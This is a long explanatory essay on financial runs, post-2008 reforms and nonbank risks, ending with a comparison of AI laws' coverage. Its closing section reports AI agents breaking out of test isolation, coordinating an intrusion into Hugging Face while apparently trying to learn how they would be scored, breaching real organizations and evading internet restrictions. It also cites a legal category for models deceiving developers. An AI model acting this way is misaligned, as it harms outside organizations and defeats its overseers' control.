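Comparing interest rates can't distinguish between a run and losses on assets as well as Taylor and Williams suggest. In a run, a borrower becomes more likely to fail because its other lenders are leaving, so the fear of failure rises even if its assets haven't changed. Frightened investors also rush to lend against Treasury securities, which lowers the secured rate and widens its gap with the unsecured rate.

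Taylor adds that market stress rose more after the government began presenting its rescue plan on September 19 than right after Lehman failed. He infers that confusion about policy did more damage than the bankruptcy. But the run on money market funds had begun a few days before the announcement and may have caused the stress instead.

Peter Wallison, a member of the commission, blamed government housing policy in his dissent from its report. He argued that requirements to finance more homes for low- and middle-income buyers had led Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders to lower their standards. By his count, half of all American mortgages in 2008, or 27 million, were subprime or otherwise risky. If so, lenders to any firm that held mortgage bonds had good reason to withdraw their money.

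The main problem is that Wallison's definition of a risky mortgage covers loans that performed very differently. The majority found that among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of those with Fannie and Freddie loans were seriously behind on their payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of those whose loans were in private securities. The worst loans went mainly into the bonds that dealers and conduits financed with short-term debt. Housing policy can't be dismissed, because Fannie and Freddie suffered enormous losses and the government took control of them a week before Lehman failed. But it doesn't explain why investors also fled securities backed by car loans and credit card debt.

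Insured banks failed in large numbers too. By the FDIC's count, 25 failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. The largest was Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets. Regulators closed it in September 2008 after heavy losses on mortgages, even though it had deposit insurance and access to the discount window. This is good evidence that extending the protections of the 1930s to investment banks would not have prevented the losses or all of the failures.

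Extending bank-run protections to shadow banks would probably have made their failures less disruptive. Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in about ten days, roughly 9 percent of its deposits, but regulators sold its deposits and branches to JPMorgan Chase and depositors lost nothing. The FDIC also closed hundreds of smaller banks over the next few years without starting runs on the others. Bear Stearns, which lacked these protections, lost nearly 90 percent of its cash reserve in three days.

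### Panic and household debt as causes of the recession

In *House of Debt* (2014), Atif Mian and Amir Sufi make a broader case against the panic explanation. They argue that the recession was so deep mainly because families had borrowed too much. American household debt doubled to $14 trillion between 2000 and 2007. A family with a $100,000 house and an $80,000 mortgage loses its entire $20,000 stake if the price falls 20 percent. It then cuts its spending, and families with large debts and few other savings cut the most.

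Mian and Sufi tested this by comparing counties. If weak spending caused the job losses, restaurants and shops should have laid off more people in counties where households had the most debt, while factories that sell to the whole country should have cut jobs everywhere. They found this pattern from 2007 to 2009. In a 2012 working paper, *What Explains High Unemployment?*, they estimated that the fall in spending by indebted households accounted for almost 4 million lost jobs, or 65 percent of the total in their data.

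Bernanke compared the two explanations in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018). He sorted a large set of financial indicators into four groups, which roughly reflected the housing market, non-mortgage lending, short-term funding and the solvency of banks. He tested which groups helped predict monthly changes in economic measures such as employment and industrial production. The measures of panic, which covered short-term funding and the market for securities built from non-mortgage loans, predicted the downturn well. The housing and solvency measures added much less. Bernanke concluded that household debt contributed to the start of the recession and the slow recovery, but that the panic was the main reason the recession became so severe.

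Bernanke, who had led the Fed's response to the panic, noted that his findings helped to justify it. His method also favors sudden causes over slow ones. House prices fell for years, while employment and production dropped abruptly in the autumn of 2008. Even if household debt had been steadily weakening the economy, it would have been a poor predictor of which months were worst.

Mian and Sufi's method has the opposite weakness. The panic reached every county at about the same time, so comparing counties largely removes its effect. To estimate a national total from differences between counties, they have to make assumptions about how people divide their spending. Their study shows that household debt did a lot of damage, but it can't measure how much the panic did everywhere.

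The dates fit a combination of the two explanations. The recession began in December 2007, nine months before Lehman failed, and unemployment stayed above 8 percent for years after the panic ended. The panic fits the sudden collapse in between. The gap in protection therefore helps explain why the recession became the worst since the 1930s, although it was not the original cause of the losses.

### A warning without a forecast

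By 2005, senior officials had heard several general warnings in public, and anyone familiar with the events of 1970 knew that investors in uninsured debt could all refuse to renew it at once.

Many prominent economists expected a different crisis. They worried that the United States was borrowing too much from abroad, and that foreign investors might suddenly stop lending and cause the dollar to collapse. In 2008 investors instead bought dollars and Treasury securities. INET's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* points out that the economists' warnings drew attention away from the crisis that came.

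Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, came much closer. According to a 2008 profile in The New York Times, he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in September 2006 that a housing bust would lead to mortgage defaults, huge losses on mortgage securities and a deep recession, and that it could destroy investment banks and hedge funds. He was specific about the losses and who would suffer them, but less so about how short-term lenders would withdraw their money.

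None of these warnings described the run in enough detail to show which lenders would leave, in what order, or that some would refuse even good collateral. Regulators could not have been expected to know all this, but they didn't need to know it to require full capital against the conduits' guarantees or to collect figures on who was lending in the repo market.

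## How the protections were extended, and where later runs occurred

American regulators ended the light capital treatment of conduits in 2010, but the government did not start collecting daily figures on bilateral repo outside clearinghouses until December 2024. Most of the other reforms came between those dates. The main ones were the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, and Basel III, a 2010 international agreement on bank capital and liquidity. The reforms repaired many of the weaknesses of 2007 and 2008, but investors ran on money market funds again in March 2020, and depositors ran on an insured bank in March 2023.

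### Banks, conduits and repo

Basel III raised the minimum common equity of a bank from 2 to 4.5 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, and restricted dividends and bonuses at banks with less than 7 percent. It also introduced a liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress ≥ 100 percent

Regulators set the outflow a bank has to assume for each kind of funding. In the American version, adopted in 2014, the assumed outflow is 3 percent for the most stable insured deposits, typically 40 percent for uninsured deposits that ordinary companies don't need for daily operations, and 100 percent for overnight repo backed by hard-to-sell bonds.

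The investment bank in the earlier example passed the SEC's liquidity test with $10 billion in cash and $80 billion of overnight repo. If its collateral consisted of private mortgage bonds and it had no cash coming in, the new ratio would require at least $80 billion of liquid assets. The ratio is more lenient about safe collateral, and lets a bank assume that everyone who lends against Treasury securities will renew, although Lehman's lenders stopped renewing those loans too. This is a smaller mistake than the SEC's, because a bank that gets its Treasuries back can usually sell them the same day. But in March 2020, even Treasuries were hard to sell until the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of them.

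Conduits lost their main advantage when new accounting standards took effect in 2010. A firm that directs a vehicle's activities and bears a significant part of its gains or losses must now put the vehicle on its balance sheet. Regulators also ended the exclusion that had kept those assets out of risk-based capital calculations. A bank that had needed $0.8 million of capital for a conduit with $100 million of ordinary loans then needed about $8 million. By the mid-2010s the ABCP market had shrunk to less than $300 billion, though much of the decline came during the run, before the rules changed.

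The tri-party repo reforms dealt mainly with the clearing banks. In 2011 the banks moved the unwind from the morning to the afternoon, and over the next few years they reduced the share of the market they financed during the day from all of it to less than a tenth. Dealers therefore depend much less on a clearing bank's willingness to lend each morning. But JPMorgan later left the business, leaving BNY Mellon with nearly all of it. Cash lenders can still withdraw when an overnight loan ends, and if a dealer fails, its lenders may all sell the same collateral at once.

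### Narrower emergency lending

Dodd-Frank also limited the Federal Reserve's section 13(3) lending power, which the Fed had used to support Bear Stearns and AIG. The Fed can no longer design a loan for a single firm. It must lend through a program with broad eligibility, which it later defined as at least five eligible firms. The Treasury secretary must approve the program, and insolvent firms can't borrow. In 2008 Congress had already barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. In place of individual rescues, Dodd-Frank let the FDIC take over and wind down a failing nonbank whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system.

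The limits give creditors less reason to expect a rescue, but they also make the backstop less certain. They caused little delay in March 2020, when the Fed announced programs for dealers, commercial paper and money market funds within two days. But that crisis began with a pandemic, and a Treasury secretary might hesitate longer if the firms in trouble had caused the crisis.

### Money market funds and the run of March 2020

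The SEC changed its rules for money market funds three times. The table shows the provisions that matter most for a run on institutional prime funds.

| | 2010 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets the fund can turn into cash within a day | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Assets it can turn into cash within a week | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Share price | Fixed at $1 | Moves with the value of the assets | Moves with the value of the assets |
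| Suspending redemptions | Only to close the fund | Up to 10 business days if weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | Only to close the fund |
| Fee for leaving | No special provision | Up to 2% if weekly liquid assets fall below 30% | Required on days of heavy withdrawals, if selling assets would be costly |

The 2010 rules would have helped a sound fund like Putnam's pay its investors in 2008. The 2014 rules went further and removed the fixed price. Before they took full effect in October 2016, investors who valued the fixed price moved more than $1 trillion from prime funds to government funds, which could keep it.

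The fees and suspensions were meant to slow a run that had already started, but a fund's investors would know about them in advance and might withdraw early to avoid them. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi, 2014) shows how this could happen, using a model in the tradition of Diamond and Dybvig. In the model, some investors learn that a fund's assets may have lost value. They would otherwise wait to find out whether the assets had, but the threat of a fee or suspension may lead them to withdraw at once, because by the time they know, they might be unable to get their money.

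Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $100 of assets, $40 of which it can turn into cash within a week. If investors redeem 15 shares and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has $25 of liquid assets left out of $85, or 29 percent, which is low enough that it may suspend redemptions. An investor who expects others to redeem 15 shares this week should therefore redeem before them, even if she doesn't expect the fund to lose money.

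In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion from institutional prime funds open to the public, or roughly 30 percent of their assets. Institutional prime funds had lost the same percentage in four weeks in 2008, when they were much larger. By 2020 the funds' shares no longer had a fixed price, so rounding the price to $1 can't have been the only cause of runs. Forced sales could still hurt investors who stayed.

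Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that withdrawals were larger from funds with fewer weekly liquid assets, and concluded that the threat of fees and suspensions had made the run worse. Investors may instead have feared losses, since a fund with few liquid assets is more likely to have to sell at a loss. But fund managers' behavior supports the paper's conclusion. Some sold longer-term debt in a bad market instead of using their liquid assets, which kept those assets above 30 percent. The liquid assets that the SEC had required for emergencies were therefore partly unusable during the run. No fund imposed a fee or suspended redemptions, so any harm from these provisions came from the fear that funds would use them.

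The Federal Reserve stopped the run with a lending program much like the one it had used for the funds in 2008. In 2023, the SEC removed the link to the 30 percent threshold. An institutional prime fund must now charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of its assets, unless the cost of selling assets would be negligible. The fee is meant to cover that cost. If the fee is half a percent, investors redeeming $100 million pay $500,000, so those who stay don't have to. This design is better because it charges investors for the cost of their leaving, though it may still reward those who leave the day before a large withdrawal.

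In November 2024 the Federal Reserve judged that the new rules had made prime funds more resilient, but added that short-term investment funds outside the rules were still growing (regreport.info, *Funding risk vulnerabilities remain ‘notable’ among banks*, 2024).

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), with $209 billion of assets, had deposit insurance, access to the discount window and a full set of supervisors. But its depositors were mostly technology companies and their investors, whose accounts were far above the $250,000 insurance limit, so about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

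SVB had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealized losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were more than $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. On the evening of Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of other bonds and a plan to raise more than $2 billion of new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. Together these sums were more than four-fifths of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost about 9 percent of its deposits in ten days.

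SVB had access to the discount window but could not borrow enough to survive, because it had pledged too little collateral in advance and could not move more in time. The bank was also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio. In 2018 Congress had raised the size at which the strictest rules apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed its requirements for banks of SVB's size. The Fed calculated in its own review that under the earlier rules SVB would have been 17 percent short of the required liquid assets in February 2023. Closing that gap would have made the bank safer, but the ratio assumes that 40 percent of uninsured company deposits leave in a month, so a reserve built on that assumption could not have covered withdrawals on this scale in two days.

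On Sunday, March 12, the government promised to repay every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, another bank with large uninsured deposits. The Fed also offered banks one-year loans against the face value of their government-backed bonds, so they could raise cash without selling the bonds at a loss. As in 2008, the government announced the most important protection after the run.

Some banks have since extended insurance privately through reciprocal deposit networks, in which they swap pieces of large deposits so that each piece is below the insurance limit. A company can therefore insure a large balance through a single bank. The Federal Reserve's *Funding Risks* reports that regional banks increased their use of these deposits after 2023 but warns that the deposits may be less stable in times of stress than ordinary insured deposits.

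It also reports that many of the largest American banks hold much of their liquid reserve in long-term mortgage bonds now worth much less than their book value. Selling the bonds would reduce the banks' reported capital, so in a crisis they would probably borrow against them in the repo market. The banks' liquidity therefore depends partly on repo lenders, as Bear Stearns' did, although the banks can also borrow at the discount window.

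Supervision has recently become lighter. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). SVB's record gives this change some support, since examiners had 31 open findings against the bank and still acted too slowly on its exposure to interest rates. But some of those findings concerned weak management, which often comes before financial loss. In September the Fed voted 6–1 to ask for public comment each year on the scenarios and models in its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment may expose errors in the tests, but it also helps banks prepare for the scenario they will face.

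### Where money can leave quickly now

The Federal Reserve uses the word runnable for money that investors can withdraw at short notice. The largest categories at the end of 2025 were:

| Kind of funding | Amount | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | $7.7 trillion | 13.0% |
| Uninsured deposits | $7.6 trillion | 7.7% |
| Repo | $5.9 trillion | 19.1% |
| Commercial paper | $1.4 trillion | 12.2% |
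| Cash taken in securities lending | $1.2 trillion | 13.8% |
| Total, including smaller categories | $27.0 trillion | 12.0% |

The total was 86 percent of the country's annual output, near the middle of its historical range. More of the money is also in safer places. Government funds, which hold only government and agency debt and repo backed by it, had $6.4 trillion of the $7.7 trillion in money market funds. Institutional prime funds, the kind that suffered most in 2008 and 2020, had 3 percent.

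But offshore money market funds and other cash-management funds held another $2.2 trillion, and many of them invest much as prime funds do. The Fed estimates that the most similar ones hold between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, and says gaps in the data prevent a more precise estimate. The SEC's improved rules for prime funds would not apply if a run started in these funds.

Nonbank finance has grown worldwide too. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body of regulators and central banks, counts $256.8 trillion of nonbank financial assets in 2024, or 51 percent of all financial assets. That total includes pension funds and insurers, though most of their customers can't withdraw money at short notice. The board also has a narrower measure, which covers only firms and funds whose lending may create bank-like risks. It was $76.3 trillion, up 12 percent in a year.

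**Stablecoins** are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with reserves. Their total value reached about $320 billion by early 2026. A run occurred in March 2023, when the company behind USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was at SVB. USDC fell to about 87 cents before the government guaranteed SVB's deposits.

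Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, only approved subsidiaries of insured banks and other issuers that the OCC or a state approves may issue these tokens. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that foreign issuers can register separately. Issuers must back each dollar of tokens with a dollar of cash, short-term Treasuries or similar assets. This removes most of the maturity transformation, so a stablecoin is closer to a government money market fund than to a bank. But the law doesn't insure the tokens, and an issuer can still keep part of its reserves in uninsured deposits.

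The law also forbids issuers to pay interest, as the 1933 Act did for banks' demand deposits. Some trading platforms already get around the ban by paying rewards to people who hold stablecoins, since the platforms aren't the issuers. If people move money from bank deposits into stablecoins, banks may have less to lend. *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (Liang and Neiman, 2026) warns that growth in stablecoins could make credit scarcer for small businesses.

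The OCC issued its final rule in October 2026, to take effect on January 18, 2027. Most other agencies were still working on theirs. In November, the FDIC and the Treasury sent rules to the White House for final approval (Keely 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*).

**Private credit** is lending that nonbanks negotiate directly with companies. In the United States it totals about $1.4 trillion, or 10 percent of the debt of nonfinancial corporations. Most of the money is in funds that lock it up for seven to ten years, so investors can't run on them. But managers have also raised money from individuals through funds that allow withdrawals, usually once a quarter and often capped at about 5 percent of the fund's net assets. These funds hold about a fifth of private credit funds' net assets.

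Withdrawal requests rose sharply after some large borrowers defaulted and as investors worried that artificial intelligence would hurt software companies. In early 2026 several funds received requests far above the 5 percent cap, and most managers enforced it. The cap prevents a sudden forced sale of loans, but it also gives investors a reason to exaggerate their requests. If investors ask for 20 percent of a fund and it pays out 5 percent, each gets a quarter of what they requested, so someone who needs $10,000 would have to ask for $40,000. The Fed described the withdrawals as manageable. The Financial Stability Board says regulatory data on private credit are severely limited, which makes it less able to judge the worldwide market.

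Off-balance-sheet vehicles have returned, this time to finance data centers and similar infrastructure. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports the Fed's finding that debt, guarantees and future leases for this infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion. The Fed warned that large technology companies might be exposed to much bigger losses than their balance sheets show. Banks' balance sheets similarly understated their exposure to the conduits they had guaranteed. But the data-center vehicles can suffer the same kind of run only if they depend on short-term lenders.

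### Listing firms

Regulators can extend protections by choosing individual firms or by covering an activity wherever it takes place. Dodd-Frank relied on the first method for nonbanks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, which can place a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The decision requires a two-thirds vote, including the secretary's.

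The council designated four firms between 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court canceled its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs. The council released GE Capital that year, after the company had sold most of its financial businesses and cut its short-term borrowing. This was arguably a success, since the designation gave the company a reason to become less dangerous. The council released AIG and Prudential during the first Trump administration. It has designated no firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

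In March 2026 the council proposed making designation a last resort (Federal Register, 2026). It would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity, and would designate a firm only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs, a test that Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects to the MetLife ruling. The council would also have to find a risk of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher standard than it adopted in 2023, and first give the firm a chance to fix the problem. Asset managers and insurers welcomed the plan, which would make designation "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026).

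The council reasonably argues that existing regulators know their markets best and that singling out one firm gives its competitors an advantage. But the council can only recommend stricter rules for an activity, and regulators are free to refuse. If no regulator has authority over the activity, there may be nobody to act on the recommendation.

The proposal would also have the council estimate how likely a firm is to get into trouble, using market prices among other measures. Gorton and Metrick's market measure of banks' fear gave almost no warning in 2007. The council concedes that failures are hard to predict and says it would not have to find that a failure was likely. In July 2026 it was still working on the final guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) records votes only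 on the budget and minutes at the September meeting.

Listing also has a weakness that no change in the guidance would fix. A list of large firms would have included the investment banks, but it would probably have missed the hundreds of ABCP programs that suffered runs and the Reserve Primary Fund, which held less than 2 percent of the money in its sector.

### Covering the activity

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) already describes the risk of maturity transformation without mentioning a firm's legal form. Morgan Ricks, a law professor who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, would base the rules on that activity.

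In *The Money Problem* (2016), Ricks argues that short-term debt works as money for the companies and funds that hold it, and that only licensed banks should be allowed to issue it. Those banks would have to meet capital requirements, limit their investments and pay fees to the government. In return, the government would insure all their short-term debt, with no limit per depositor. Other financial firms would, with some exceptions, have to fund themselves with equity and long-term debt. An investment bank, for example, could still own $100 billion of bonds but could not finance them with overnight loans.

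This would have covered the conduits, the dealers and the money market funds under one rule, and full insurance would have removed the reason for SVB's depositors to run. But much of the $27 trillion in the Fed's table would have to move into licensed banks or become long-term funding, which usually costs more, and borrowers would pay some of the extra cost. The government would also guarantee far more money than it does now, so it would depend even more on supervisors to notice when a bank takes too much risk.

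Geithner's proposals in June 2008 were less drastic. He wanted a single set of capital and liquidity requirements for every institution central to short-term funding, including the big investment banks. He did not think capital rules for hedge funds were desirable or feasible. Supervisors would instead limit how much regulated firms lent to hedge funds, and push for more collateral in good times so that haircuts wouldn't have to rise sharply in bad ones. With this approach, regulators don't have to list every borrower, but it works only if the unregulated firms get much of their money from regulated ones.

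Some evidence supports his warning that strict rules could push capital to firms they don't cover. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, studied American guidance from 2013 that discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies. The largest, most closely supervised banks cut back on this lending, and nonbanks took over some of it. The nonbanks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans. The guidance reduced banks' direct lending, but it is less clear that it made the financial system safer. Geithner's approach could have caught some of this shift through banks' loans to nonbanks, while a list of large firms might have missed it.

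Firms can avoid a rule about activities in other ways. If the rule covers debt due within a year, a firm can issue 13-month notes and informally promise to buy them back early. It can also sell shares instead of debt. Bond mutual funds let investors withdraw daily from $5 trillion of assets, some of which could be hard to sell in a crisis, but the Fed leaves them out of its total for runnable money. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include private credit funds. Their shares are legally equity and investors can usually withdraw only a small part each quarter, so a ban on short-term debt would probably not cover them, even though many of their investors tried to leave at once in early 2026.

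## What AI rules cover and what falls outside them

AI laws have a regulatory perimeter too. The main ones apply to companies that train very large models, and some of the duties they impose begin only when a company releases such a model. But in 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers while the agents' developers were still testing them. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Whether a law covers break-ins during testing depends on what triggers the law's duties.

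### What triggers each rule

Most lawmakers chose to determine which AI models a rule covers by the amount of computation used to train them, because a company can estimate it before training begins. A rule with a compute threshold applies once training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European threshold is 10^25. If 10,000 chips each did 10^15 operations a second without a pause, they would reach the American threshold in about 116 days and the European one in about 12 days.

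| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on models at release, report incidents, summarize risks from internal use | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
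| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same core duties, plus a disclosure statement | Attorney General and a new state office | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Same as California | Same core duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody | September 29, 2026 |

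Crossing the EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the strictest tier. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a model can also enter that tier because evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or because the Commission decides that it has them. This lets the EU reach a small but dangerous model, which no American law in the table can do.

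California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started training one and intends to pass it. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model and report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, are large frontier developers, and must also write, publish, and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

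The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents, but this law sets no fine if it doesn't.

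New York's governor signed a different law in December 2025 and then negotiated an amendment that replaced much of it with California's text. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will collect these statements and publish a list of the companies that filed them. The fine for developing a model without a statement is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. The amendment cut the maximum penalties for other violations by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,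 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois enacted the third law of this kind in July 2026. Illinois is the only state that requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

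Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. This makes it easier for companies to comply, but any gap in California's definitions probably exists in all three states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, uses the same threshold. A Utah bill that failed in February after the White House opposed it used both the 10^26 and $500 million figures.

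The state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its sponsors proposed to let stricter state laws stand. By the end of that month Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), although a 2025 executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

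The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only rule in the table without legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The signers promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord has no threshold, so in principle it covers models of any size, but it applies to only six companies. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, observes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test.

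### Five cases near the boundary

The next table applies these rules to five cases. The third case has two rows because it matters whether a developer improves a model by training it more or by letting it reason longer when someone uses it. Entries for the accord apply only to the companies that signed it.

| Case | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
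| Developer uses a model only in its own work | Mostly no | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Probably |
| Model still in training or under test | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Later training takes a model past the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model below the threshold reasons longer in use | Only if the Commission decides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outsider modifies an open-weight model | Only after very large changes | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never | No |
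| Firm that trains no models builds an agent | Not under the model rules | No | No | No | No |

The Illinois column is based on the assumption that the state's definitions work like California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's account indicates they do. No court has yet interpreted any of the three states' definitions.

### Models that a developer uses only internally

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model. Months before customers can use a new model, a company might have it write most of the company's software, including the software that trains the next model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that internal deployments often involve the most capable versions and are among the least governed uses of AI, because rules attached to products apply mainly at release. Mehta proposes covering internal deployments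 with safety requirements modeled on bank capital requirements.

The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on a company while it develops a model for sale, but as Mehta notes, a tool that the company never intends to sell or otherwise put on the market falls largely outside the Act.

The American state laws cover some risks from models that companies use internally. In California, a large developer's framework must explain how the company manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois require similar summaries. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes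 risks from developing and storing a model, so companies must address safety before launch.

These duties leave most decisions to the developer. It sets its own danger thresholds, does its own assessments, and sends the state a summary. If it decides a model is safe enough to be given wide access to the company's computers, California officials have no power under this law to make it wait. They can sue if they discover that the company has ignored its own framework. Illinois' auditors, who check compliance, may catch some violations starting in 2028.

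The revenue test creates another gap. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model above the threshold, and uses it only for research. The company has no revenue, so it doesn't count as a large developer, and none of California's duties on internal use apply to it. Because it hasn't released the model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it either. It must report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under this law for violating either requirement.

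New York's original law would have covered this company. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test. This spares small firms that can't afford compliance staff, but a company that can spend billions on training can afford them even without customers. A research subsidiary of a rich company would have to count its parent's revenue, which narrows the gap.

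### Models under training or test

The state laws apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A model halfway through training may therefore not be a frontier model yet, even though its owner is already a frontier developer. A company could read this to mean that its framework doesn't have to cover the model until it meets the definition. The wording allows this reading, but it is a poor one because the laws treat development as a source of catastrophic risk.

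Testing a model doesn't trigger the release report. The laws define deployment as making a model available to others, and exclude cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion is sensible, since a developer would otherwise have to publish a report before letting outside experts look for problems. It is less clear whether testing counts as "internal use", which would bring it under the duties on internal risk, because the laws don't define the term.

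The European rules cover part of this period. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The accord goes further on paper, because its signers promised to monitor models during training and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

That promise refers to an earlier incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed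 the attack on July 16. Four days later, according to OpenAI's incident report, the company concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

Other companies had similar problems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organizations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests went back to April. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Mascellino also describes an incident at Meta.

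These incidents are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. They are weaker evidence that the laws should cover more companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already clearly covered. SB 53 was in force in July and required both companies to have a framework that dealt with internal risks. Similarly, the banks that sponsored conduits were already regulated.

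They may not have had to report the incidents. California's law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

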